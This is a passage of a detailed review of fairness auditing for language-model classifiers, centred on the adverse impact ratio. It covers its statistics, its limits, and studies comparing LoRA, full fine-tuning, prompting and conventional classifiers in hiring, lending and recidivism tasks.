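The review experiment is less relevant to demographic fairness than its terms suggest, because its "majority" and "minority" groups are positive and negative texts, the classes the model has to predict. An AIR would not be meaningful for these groups, since a perfect classifier would select every text in one and none in the other. The accuracy gap between the classes is closer to a measure of label bias, and the results suggest that low-rank LoRA corrects this bias less completely than full fine-tuning in some models. With GPT-2 on one dataset, the gap was 17.4 points at rank 2 and 8.8 after full fine-tuning. With the larger OPT 1.3B, it was 6.9 and 7.4.

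The toxicity experiment is better evidence that low ranks preserve old behaviour. Das and colleagues also compared the next-word probabilities of Llama-2 7B before and after fine-tuning. The probabilities moved further at higher ranks, and full fine-tuning moved them much further than any LoRA version did. But the paper gives a single learning rate (the size of each training step) for this task. A rate that suits full fine-tuning can be too low for LoRA, so the low-rank models may simply have had too little training.

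Ding and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing models that performed about equally well on the task. They repeated their main classification experiments with five random seeds and tried ranks up to 4,096. They found some cases where LoRA was less fair. On photographs of faces, it increased some gaps between racial groups with a small image model, but not with a stronger one. They reported demographic parity only as a difference in rates, so their results don't give an AIR.

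A limited capacity to learn can help when the training data are biased. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues trained models to translate from Turkish on examples that always used the stereotyped pronoun. Llama-2 7B learned less of the stereotype with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though Mistral 7B learned about as much either way. If low LoRA ranks keep more of the original model, they should worsen the disparities inherited from it and reduce those learned from the labels.

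Later tests mostly support Ding and colleagues. *FairLoRA* (Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three image models and found no systematic disadvantage for particular groups, even at the lowest rank tested. Taraghi and colleagues studied 235 language models fine-tuned on ordinary conversations and found that LoRA generally disturbed fairness less than methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and train extra vectors placed before the prompt. Because the study used the starting models as its baseline, it does not show whether full fine-tuning would have done better.

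*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined hidden preferences that models pick up from training data. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, these preferences transferred most strongly at rank 1 and steadily less up to rank 256. Full fine-tuning on the same amount of data did not transfer them at all. The preferences were unrelated to demographic groups, but the result complicates the idea that low ranks simply learn less. A low rank can strengthen an unintended side effect of the data, the opposite of what the toxicity experiment would suggest.

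On this evidence, choosing LoRA is unlikely by itself to explain an AIR below 0.8. It more plausibly contributes indirectly, by changing which answer word the model tends to output and how many cases fall close to the cutoff. Findings on closeness to the cutoff conflict. Das and colleagues found that lower ranks left GPT-2's scores closer to the boundary between the classes, while Ding and colleagues found that LoRA produced scores more concentrated near 0 and 1 than full fine-tuning did.

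### What a cutoff cannot create

If two groups have the same distribution of scores, any cutoff selects the same share of each, apart from chance. The shares also stay equal if a constant is added to everyone's log-odds, or if decisions are sampled at any temperature. When the score distributions differ, the cutoff can make the resulting gap in selection rates larger or smaller. In the bell-curve example, the decision step explains why the AIR is 0.61 rather than 0.90, but not why group B's mean score is 0.3 standard deviations lower.

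Two groups with the same average score can still have different selection rates if their scores are spread differently. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. At a cutoff of 0, the model selects half of each group. At a cutoff of 1, it selects 15.9% of group A and 10.6% of group B, an AIR of 0.67. At a cutoff of −1, group B has the higher selection rate, and the AIR for group A is 0.94. The cutoff therefore determines which group is at a disadvantage, but only because the groups' score distributions already differ.

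If the model refuses more often for one group, refusals can produce a disparity among people with identical scores. The disparity starts with a difference in how the model responds to the groups, and the program's rule for unreadable answers then turns the refusals into rejections. Likewise, if the preference for "No" is stronger for one group's applications, it is no longer a constant and lowers that group's scores relative to the other's. The explanation for that difference has to come from pre-training, alignment or the task data.

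## The view that the ratio alone cannot show bias

Some researchers doubt that a low ratio is a sign that something went wrong, as the explanations so far assume. They consider a classifier biased if it treats equally qualified people differently because of their group, and the AIR doesn't measure that. It compares groups of real applicants, who may differ in their qualifications, the jobs they apply for and luck. The ratio can therefore fall below 0.8 without bias in this sense, or stay above 0.8 despite it.

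### What a pass or a failure leaves open

An unbiased classifier can fail because the groups' base rates differ, and a biased one can pass if it disadvantages the better-qualified group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 400 qualified people in group A and 500 in group B. A classifier that selects all 400 qualified people in group A, 400 of the 500 in group B, and nobody else has an AIR of 1, even though it rejects one in five of the qualified people in group B and none in group A. Choosing applicants by lottery would also give a ratio close to 1.

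In the name-swapping experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the candidate with the White-coded name in 953 of those pairs, and only the candidate with the Black-coded name in 443. If names had no effect, the two counts would be about equal, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. The model clearly responded to the names, yet its estimated AIR of 0.98 easily passes the four-fifths threshold.

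Defenders of the ratio reply that outcomes matter whatever their cause. An applicant whom the model rejects loses the interview, whether the reason was a name, a gap in employment or a badly chosen threshold. The ratio also needs no true labels, which is an advantage when the only labels are recruiters' past decisions. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how good the applicants in their hiring data were. They argue that this does not affect their finding of adverse impact, since a disparity can be enough to start an investigation. The three-step legal test also starts with a disparity and then leaves the employer to justify the practice.

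This reply works better for failures than for passes. After a failure, the employer has a result to explain and usually has the best data for explaining it. A developer who blames a low ratio on qualifications without measuring them has not explained it. But the reply doesn't make a pass reassuring, because the same mixture of causes that can produce a low ratio can also produce a high one despite unequal treatment.

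### How much of the ratio could be chance

Even with a fair procedure, two groups will rarely have exactly the same selection rate. To see how far chance could have moved the ratio, an analyst can calculate a confidence interval. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the AIR. If s is a group's selection rate and n is the number of people in it, then

standard error of ln(AIR) = √[(1 − s₁) ÷ (n₁ × s₁) + (1 − s₂) ÷ (n₂ × s₂)]

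For a classifier that selects 300 of 600 applicants in group A and 140 of 400 in group B, the two terms are 0.5 ÷ 300 and 0.65 ÷ 140, and the standard error is 0.079. The ratio is 0.70, and its logarithm is −0.357. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.512 and −0.201, which convert back to a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.82. The ratio is clearly below 1 but not clearly below 0.8. To bring the top of the interval down to 0.8 at the same selection rates, the analyst would need about 1,360 applicants instead of 1,000.

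If the sample were a tenth the size, with 30 of 60 people selected in group A and 14 of 40 in group B, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the interval would run from 0.43 to 1.15. That interval would be compatible with both severe adverse impact and a slight advantage for group B.

*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives an interval for the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. This makes little difference for the 1,000 applicants, where the interval is 0.59 to 0.81. For the 100 applicants, it is about 0.36 to 1.04. The logarithm is safer in small samples because a ratio's sampling distribution is lopsided, and an interval built on the ratio can extend below zero. Neither method works if the classifier selects nobody from one group. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) calls for Fisher's exact test when a sample has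 fewer than 30 people. That test directly calculates how often a split at least as uneven would occur if selection were unrelated to group.

Large samples create the opposite problem. If a model selects 50% of 10,000 people in one group and 48% of 10,000 in another, the difference is statistically significant, although the AIR is 0.96. Hickman and colleagues focused on the ratio in their study of 2,501 applicants because even minor gaps become significant in samples of thousands. A ratio reported with its interval shows both the size of the disparity and the uncertainty about it, which neither a ratio alone nor a significance test does.

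The interval accounts only for chance variation in who applied. Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed can also change its decisions, and a developer can measure that variation only by repeating the training.

### The same applicants under two tests

The main alternative to the AIR is a correspondence experiment, which changes only the signs of group membership in an applicant's file and compares the decisions. Gaebler, Goel, Huq and Tambe's *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* applied both tests to the same applicants. The researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs at a large public school district in Texas through a public records request. They kept the 801 applicants who had submitted a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions. Of these, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were White and 10% were Hispanic.

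GPT-3.5 received the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It wrote a summary of the applicant's qualifications and gave several ratings from 1 to 5, ending with an overall hiring recommendation. The researchers then computed the AIR at three cutoffs.

| Minimum rating for selection | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Near parity | Near parity |
| 4 | Near parity | White applicants selected more often |
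| 5 | Women selected more often | Black and Hispanic applicants selected more often |

Changing the cutoff from 4 to 5 reversed which racial groups had higher selection rates, but the intervals were too wide to draw a firm conclusion from the reversal. About 23% of applicants received a 5 (the published shares for the four ratings add up to 110%, so this figure is approximate). With roughly 360 Black and 312 White applicants, and 23% of each group selected, the formula above gives an interval of 0.76 to 1.32 around a ratio of exactly 1. For the roughly 80 Hispanic applicants, the interval would be 0.64 to 1.57. Even equal selection rates at that cutoff would not have ruled out a true ratio below 0.8. At a minimum rating of 3, where the model selected nearly everyone, the interval for Black applicants would be only about 0.97 to 1.04.

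The group labels also contained some error. The applicants had not stated their race or gender, so a researcher assigned both from the videos. A second person who checked 50 applicants agreed on gender in 98% of cases and on race in 90%. Random mistakes of this kind tend to pull the ratio towards 1 because they mix the groups together.

For the correspondence experiment, the researchers made eight versions of every real application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). They changed names, titles and pronouns to match, replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random, and removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the versions. On average the models rated female versions moderately higher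 than male ones, and Asian, Black and Hispanic versions moderately higher than White ones. The racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 with reworded prompts, without the interview transcripts, with an instruction to follow the EEOC's guidelines, and with the district's name changed to that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the preferences come from training intended to correct bias, but does not test this.

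The paired versions share the same work history and interview answers, so qualifications can't explain a difference in their ratings. With a minimum rating of 4, White applicants did better in the real pool, even though the model rated versions with the other groups' names slightly higher in the experiment. The names are therefore unlikely to have caused that gap, which could come from differences between the applicants, other cues in their files or chance.

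The later work covered eleven models. According to its *Supplemental Material*, the ratios varied widely between models, largely because some gave much lower ratings than others. Almost all could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cutoff. Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its ratio at that cutoff was zero. But changing the signs of race and gender moved hiring rates by only a few percentage points, with the largest effects at the highest cutoffs. At a selection rate of around 20%, a three-point difference would mean an AIR of about 0.87. Names and pronouns therefore probably account for only part of the failures in the real pool.

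The rate of unusable answers can also differ by group, though this is rarely measured. Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable rating for 25.7% of the synthetic applications, and it failed 6.3 percentage points more often on Asian versions than on White ones. If a system counted those answers as rejections, Asian candidates would have an AIR of about 0.92 even if the model selected the same share of rated applications from both groups. Each of the other ten models gave unusable answers less than 2% of the time.

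### Why blinding satisfies only one of the tests

The researchers also removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the real applications and had GPT-3.5 rate them again. The AIRs barely changed. A correspondence experiment on the same blinded system would find no effect, because the versions of a file differ only in the details that the software removes. The model would receive identical text for each version, so any difference in ratings would be random.

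An employer could therefore install a filter for names, pass a correspondence experiment perfectly and have the same adverse impact as before. The blinded files still contained plenty of information about group membership. An applicant's past jobs or way of speaking can suggest a group. The researchers converted each file into a vector and trained a simple classifier to predict race and gender from it. In the 2024 paper, the predictions remained quite accurate after blinding, though usually less so than before. In the later supplement, which used a larger model to produce the vectors, blinding made little difference to accuracy.

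| Possible source of the disparity | AIR | Experiment that swaps names and pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Model responds to names or pronouns | Reflects it, unless another difference offsets it | Detects it |
| Model responds to other cues, such as dialect or past jobs | Reflects it | Misses it, because every version contains the same cues |
| Groups have different qualifications | Reflects it | Holds qualifications equal |
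| Chance differences in who applied | Reflects them, strongly in small pools | Removes them by comparing versions of the same file |

Changing more cues makes a correspondence experiment broader, but the researcher then has to decide which cues signal group membership and which are qualifications. Fluency in Spanish may suggest that an applicant is Hispanic and also be useful in the job. Keita and colleagues included affiliations and languages in their twelve versions of each résumé, and they acknowledge that a model could treat some of these cues as relevant experience.

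Their results also depended on the model's task. The male versions received higher salary estimates, but the lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. In written recommendations, models described the female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, though most of this difference came from wording that the researchers had put into the résumés. An experiment on salary estimates therefore can't establish whether the same model is biased when it screens applicants. The experiment should test the decision that the employer will use the model to make.

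### Pooling jobs and dividing groups

The ratio also depends on how the analyst groups the decisions. If a model selects 60% of men and 30% of women for one job, and the reverse for another with the same numbers of applicants, the pooled AIR is 1 although the ratio for each job is 0.5. Pooling can also produce a failing ratio when the classifier selects both groups at the same rate within each job. If it selects 80% of each group's applicants for one job and 20% for another, and 80% of group A but only 40% of group B apply for the first job, the overall selection rates are 68% and 44%, and the pooled AIR is 0.65.

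Bommasani and colleagues' study of four million job applications shows how much disparity can be hidden by pooling the data. The applications came from pymetrics, the vendor that released the Audit-AI software, and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's game-based classifiers, which were not language models, recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5. The company had earlier pooled all applications and found no group below the four-fifths threshold, and the new study confirmed that result for the pooled data.

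The researchers then analysed each position separately, including only those where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Share with adverse impact | Share after correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
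| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After the correction, about a tenth of the positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, but these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most selected group in each affected position, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more. These disparities remained even though the vendor tried to remove them from every model before using it. Combining positions by type of occupation also hid nearly all of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had combined ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

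These percentages may not hold for language models that read résumés, but the problem with pooling applies to any classifier because it comes from averaging rates. An employer that uses one fine-tuned model for twenty kinds of job needs a separate ratio for each. Bommasani and colleagues recommend separate ratios to auditors in general and note that New York City's guidance appears to merge a vendor's data across jobs and employers.

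A similar problem arises with intersectional groups, which combine two or more characteristics. Suppose a model selects 38% of Black men, 54% of Black women, and 50% of both White men and White women, and the four groups are equal in size. Black applicants have a ratio of 0.92 to White applicants, and men have a ratio of 0.85 to women. Both ratios pass, but Black men have a ratio of only 0.70 to Black women, the group selected most often. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports a similar pattern from a large randomised experiment with five leading models, which favoured women overall but put Black men at a disadvantage even when their qualifications were identical.

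Finer groups soon become too small to give a reliable ratio. In New York City's official example, the failing ratio of 0.789 came from a group of 17 people. Even if the reference group's rate were known exactly, the 95% interval would be about 0.45 to 1.39. Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest share of rejections that would be statistically significant for a group of a given size. If a model rejects half of all applicants, rejecting every member of a group of four isn't significant at the 5% level, because that would happen by chance 6% of the time. If the model rejects 90%, as it might when filling a few interview places, a group needs at least 29 members before rejecting all of them is significant.

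*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the same problem as a limit of resolution, since the uncertainty in each estimate eventually exceeds the disparity. It proposes measuring only the part of a disparity that exceeds what sampling could explain. That prevents false alarms, but a result of zero means only that the data couldn't establish a disparity. This measure can miss real discrimination against a small group, just as an audit that leaves the group out can.

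### Correcting for many comparisons

Dividing the data by job and by group also multiplies the number of tests. If an auditor makes 100 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real disparity exists, about five will look significant by chance.

Using the most selected group as the reference makes this worse, because that group's rate is often high partly by chance. If eight groups of 40 people all have a true selection rate of 50%, the highest observed rate in a typical sample is about 61% and the lowest about 39%, a ratio of roughly 0.63. An auditor who looked only at the lowest ratio would usually find a failure even though the procedure treats everyone alike.

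The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so they required a p-value below 0.0036 instead of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if no real difference exists.) Two results no longer counted as statistically significant under this stricter limit, Grok 4.1 Fast's with a p-value of 0.019 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's with one of 0.041.

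Bonferroni's correction becomes very strict with hundreds of tests, so Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with

0.05 × its rank ÷ number of tests

The analyst then finds the last p-value in the ranking that is below its limit and counts that result and every result ranked above it as significant. For Black applicants, the correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact from 136 to 82.

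The number of tests to correct for depends on who is using the results. A regulator searching hundreds of positions needs the correction to avoid pursuing chance results. The other 771 tests are irrelevant to an employer with one position, or to a rejected applicant who is suing over it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue for publishing the uncorrected results because the EEOC could choose to investigate individual employers. A correction also does not affect a ratio below 0.8 that an auditor reports without a significance test.

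### Separating qualifications from proxies

If a ratio is reliably low, the next task is to find out how much of the disparity comes from qualifications. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, split a group's effect on a model's score into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

In their analysis, qualifications are education and years of experience, and proxies are the applicant's name and home state. The direct effect is whatever remains. To isolate the effect through proxies, they estimate, for example, the average score women would get if they kept their education and experience but had men's names and home states. The estimate can depend on whether qualifications or proxies change first, so they average over both orders.

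This calculation needs résumés in which personal characteristics and qualifications are related as they are in the population. Name-swapping experiments break those relationships by design. Yu and colleagues therefore generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US survey data, census surnames and records of babies' names. Language models, and models that also read images, scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for a job. There were 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and characteristic (gender or race), each counted as a separate case.

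In 53 of these cases, both qualifications and proxies had a significant effect. In six, only qualifications did, which is the pattern an employer could most easily defend, and in another six, only proxies did. There were also six cases in which the direct and indirect effects were both significant but cancelled out, leaving no clear difference in average scores, so an analyst who compared only outcomes would have found nothing. The study measured differences in scores, not AIRs, and a cutoff could still produce unequal selection rates when the averages match.

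The direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found them in 49 of 80 cases where the résumé did not state the applicant's gender or race, and conclude that the models inferred these from names and other details. But an inference from a name should count as an effect through a proxy. The likely explanation is that the researchers grouped names into broad categories for the estimation, so the direct effect included some of the information in individual names. If so, the study understates the effect through proxies. This does not change the total effect or the conclusion that the models responded to more than education and experience.

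Applying the method to a real employer's model would be difficult. The analyst must know each applicant's group and measure everything relevant to the job, since any qualification left out may appear as a direct or proxy effect. The analyst must also judge what belongs on each path. A home address is a proxy in this study, but it could matter for a job that requires someone to arrive within half an hour. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method involves judgement and that there is no known correct answer to test the estimates against. They suggest building models with a deliberate bias along one path to see whether the method recovers it.

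### Similar approval rates with different reasons

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026), a mortgage audit, found disparities that approval rates would have missed. The audit used real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. It paired each application with a copy that placed the same applicant in a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same, and only the neighbourhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents changed.

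Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decided on 8,373 such pairs. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, choose from nine standard reasons that US lenders report. The table gives an example for each model, with the ratio of approval rates computed from the published denial rates.

| Model and neighbourhoods | Denied, minority neighbourhood | Denied, White neighbourhood | Ratio of approval rates |
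|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hispanic, New York | 54.7% | 34.0% | 0.69 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, New York | 50.4% | 37.3% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Black, New York | 68.7% | 62.5% | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B, Black, Illinois | 49.8% | 47.5% | 0.96 |

These ratios compare two versions of the same applications, so differences in applicants' finances can't explain them. They are not AIRs for a lender's actual customers. Mistral's denial rates differed significantly in only two of the 15 combinations of state and group, and the table shows its ratio for one of those two. Mistral would look close to fair on approval rates alone.

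However, when Mistral denied both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-neighbourhood versions and 2.56 for the White-neighbourhood ones, and it chose "Other" for 51.3% of the former and 7.7% of the latter. "Other" doesn't tell denied applicants what to fix before applying again, and it may not satisfy US lending rules, which require specific reasons. The AIR does not reflect these differences because all these applications count as denials.

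Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for finance, cited credit history for 52.6% of the denied applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, compared with 45.9% for the same applicants in White neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. Llama 3.1 8B cited insufficient collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the loan size relative to the property's value was the same. The models' reasons were generally a poor match for the original lenders' reasons. For three of the four models, the match was slightly worse for the minority-neighbourhood version, so the models were not simply reproducing the lenders' reasoning.

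However, the stated reasons may not explain the decisions. The required format put the decision first, so the model generated the reasons after the denial. They are better evidence of how the model treats an applicant after denial than of why it denied the loan.

The size of the gaps may also depend on this set-up. The prompts left out credit scores, savings and employment history, which could have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They also stated the percentage of minority residents outright, a much clearer signal than an address. Agarwal and colleagues used one chat format for all four models instead of the format each was trained on. They also did not test the larger models that a lender would be more likely to use.

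A classifier fine-tuned to answer only "Yes" or "No" produces no reasons to compare. If an employer or lender uses a second model to write reasons for applicants afterwards, an audit of the classifier's decisions will not cover those reasons.

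## Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers the ratio

Fine-tuning can raise or lower the AIR. In the studies below, it mostly raised the ratio when the untuned model treated the groups very differently, and lowered it when the untuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Most of the evidence comes from tables of personal records that researchers turned into text. Only one study reports selection rates for the same generative model before and after fine-tuning.

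### GPT-3.5 before and after fine-tuning

In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on three datasets common in fairness research. They prompted it with no examples (zero-shot) and with 50 solved examples, and also fine-tuned it on the full training set. For comparison, they trained a random forest and a small neural network on the same records.

One dataset, COMPAS, contains records of US defendants, and the task is to predict whether each person reoffended within two years. The inputs included the person's race, number of earlier offences and risk rating from COMPAS, the commercial program the dataset is named after. A defendant counts as selected if the model makes the favourable prediction, "Did Not Reoffend". The AIRs in the table are calculated from the published selection rates.

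| Classifier | Accuracy (Black, other) | Black defendants selected | Other defendants selected | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 66%, 66% | 39.5% | 81.7% | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples | 63%, 64% | 36.2% | 61.4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with reversed labels | 48%, 41% | 49.9% | 47.1% | 0.94 (others lower) |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 61%, 62% | 46.4% | 65.7% | 0.71 |
| Random forest | 66%, 67% | 49.6% | 76.7% | 0.65 |
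| Neural network | 67%, 66% | 46.2% | 74.2% | 0.62 |

The labels' own AIR can also be worked out from the published figures. Accuracy counts true positives and true negatives, and the selection rate counts true positives and false positives. Adding the two counts the true positives twice and everyone with an unfavourable label once, so

base rate = (accuracy + selection rate − 1) ÷ (2 × true positive rate − 1)

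For the random forest, this gives base rates of about 49% for Black defendants and 61% for the others. These rates confirm which label is favourable, since recorded reoffending is more common among Black defendants in this dataset. The labels' AIR is therefore about 0.80, which is the four-fifths threshold. Every classifier except the one with reversed examples has a lower ratio than the labels, so these classifiers' error rates must differ between the groups.

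The zero-shot result supports the inheritance view. Without training on these labels, GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as the random forest but had a lower AIR, 0.48 compared with the forest's 0.65. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5 predicted no reoffending for about 70% of the other defendants who did reoffend, but only 24% of the Black defendants who did. When Liu and colleagues removed race from the prompt, the gap in selection rates shrank from 42 percentage points to 24, so the model was responding to the stated race, although much of the gap came from the rest of the record.

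Fine-tuning then raised the AIR to 0.71, still below the four-fifths threshold. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the gaps after fine-tuning are still larger than those of conventional models. In their COMPAS results, however, the gaps are smaller, and elsewhere in the paper they describe the fine-tuned model as comparable and sometimes significantly better. But the fine-tuned model was also about five points less accurate than the random forest, and weaker predictions tend to bring selection rates closer together.

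The experiment with reversed labels is less convincing as evidence of bias inside the model, though Liu and colleagues treat it as further support. Reversing the labels also reverses the relationship between race and outcome in the examples, so a model with no bias of its own would move in the same direction if it copied the examples. The ratio of 0.94 also has little practical value, because the predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

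The task in the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census, is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Zero-shot, GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for 6.5% of women and 46.4% of men, an AIR of 0.14. With 50 examples, the AIR was 0.24. After fine-tuning, the rates were 7.9% for women and 26.9% for men, and the AIR was 0.29. Accuracy also rose, from 90% to 92% for women and from 74% to 80% for men.

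Fine-tuning raised both accuracy and the AIR here, although more accurate predictions can lower the AIR when base rates differ. The untuned model had greatly overestimated the share of men who earned a high income, and fine-tuning brought its predictions down towards the true share of about 30%. The labels' AIR was only a little over 0.4, so even perfect predictions would have failed.

On the German Credit dataset, fine-tuning lowered the ratio instead. Zero-shot, GPT-3.5 rated about 98% of both women and men as good credit risks, for an AIR of 1.00 and an accuracy of around 50%. After fine-tuning, it approved 61.9% of women and 53.2% of men, so the AIR for men was 0.86. The random forest and the neural network favoured men, with AIRs for women of 0.87 and 0.89. The labels also favoured men, with an AIR for women of about 0.79. A model that had simply learned the labels should not have favoured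 women, but the sample is too small to support further conclusions. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 42 women and 63 men, which gives the fine-tuned model's ratio a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 1.20.

The near-perfect ratio before fine-tuning came from a model whose predictions did not separate good borrowers from bad ones. Fine-tuning can also bring groups' selection rates closer together while making predictions worse. *TabTune* (2025) describes a software library for models pre-trained on tables rather than language. Full fine-tuning of one such model, TabICL, reduced the gap in selection rates from 29 percentage points to 5.5, but its accuracy fell to 46%.

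### Fine-tuned models against conventional classifiers

A larger comparison from April 2026, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, covers six tasks. It uses Adult and COMPAS again, and a dataset on credit card customers who may default. It compares fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o-mini prompted with 16 examples and with four conventional classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network.

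In the main result, fine-tuning was significantly fairer than prompting with examples in 13 of 18 comparisons (72.2%). Each comparison used one of three measures: the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, or the average gap in true and false positive rates. The fine-tuning results combine two models and four training strategies, three of which altered the training data to reduce bias, so the separate results show the effect of ordinary fine-tuning more clearly. The table gives the gap in selection rates, in percentage points, with no method applied to reduce bias.

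| Task and groups | GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | GPT-4o-mini, 16 random examples | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | Conventional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 26.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 20.3 | 18.1 |
| Income, race | 21.3 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Reoffending, sex | 23.6 | 21.3 | 22.4 | 13.4 | 28.4 |
| Reoffending, race | 60.8 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| Credit default, sex | 8.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
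| Credit default, age | 1.8 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot gap on five of the six tasks, but it did better than prompting with 16 randomly chosen examples on only three. On the measure closest to the AIR, then, its advantage over prompting with examples is much weaker than the headline result suggests.

The study reports no selection rates, so these gaps can't be converted into exact AIRs. But the AIR can't be higher than 1 minus the gap, because the reference group's selection rate can't exceed 100%. Any gap above 20 points therefore fails. For race on the reoffending task, the AIR was at most 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini zero-shot, 0.57 after fine-tuning, 0.77 for the fine-tuned Qwen model and 0.71 for the conventional classifiers.

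A model with a smaller gap can still fail, because few people in the Adult data have a high income and the selection rates are therefore low. If the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini selected about 27% of men, as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did, a gap of 16.8 points would give an AIR of about 0.38.

Fine-tuning had a better average than conventional methods in 11 of the 18 fairness comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In those comparisons, the conventional classifiers also used methods to reduce bias. When neither side used such methods, each fine-tuned model had a smaller gap in selection rates than the conventional average on four of the six tasks. These results don't suggest that fine-tuned language models are generally more or less fair than conventional classifiers.

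The reoffending task is the exception. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen were fine-tuned on the same labels, but their race gaps afterward were 43 and 23 points. GPT-4o-mini's true positive rates also differed by 62 points between the racial groups. The labels in Liu and colleagues' version of COMPAS differed by only about 12 points, and a classifier with equal error rates for both groups could not have a larger gap than its labels. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 61 points before fine-tuning, so the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning removed only part of it.

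This is close to the direct test of inheritance, in which different models learn from the same labels, but it is incomplete. The study has no zero-shot results for Qwen2.5 7B, so it doesn't show whether that model started with a smaller gap. The two models also differ in more than their initial biases. The study used one data split for fine-tuning and repeated only the testing, so its results don't show how much the gap would have changed with another training run.

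An AIR measured on a balanced test set can also make a prompted model look fairer than it would be among real applicants. Several earlier studies used test sets with balanced proportions of each group and each label. This gives the groups equal base rates, so a perfect classifier would have an AIR of 1. On the Adult data, replacing a balanced sample with a random one raised the average gap in selection rates across nine prompting methods, including zero-shot, from 7.4 to 16.2 percentage points for sex and from 5.7 to 11.5 for race.

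Conventional classifiers can also have larger disparities than the data they learn from. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an AIR of 0.643 for a gradient-boosting model (a combination of many small decision trees) on law school data. On loans from Lending Club, borrowers in the lowest income quartile defaulted 1.44 times as often as those in the highest. Logistic regression flagged them as likely defaulters 1.83 times as often, and gradient boosting did so 2.78 times as often. The loan figures compare rates of unfavourable decisions, so they are not AIRs, but they show that two classifiers trained on the same records can exaggerate a disparity by very different amounts.

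### When fine-tuning widened the gaps

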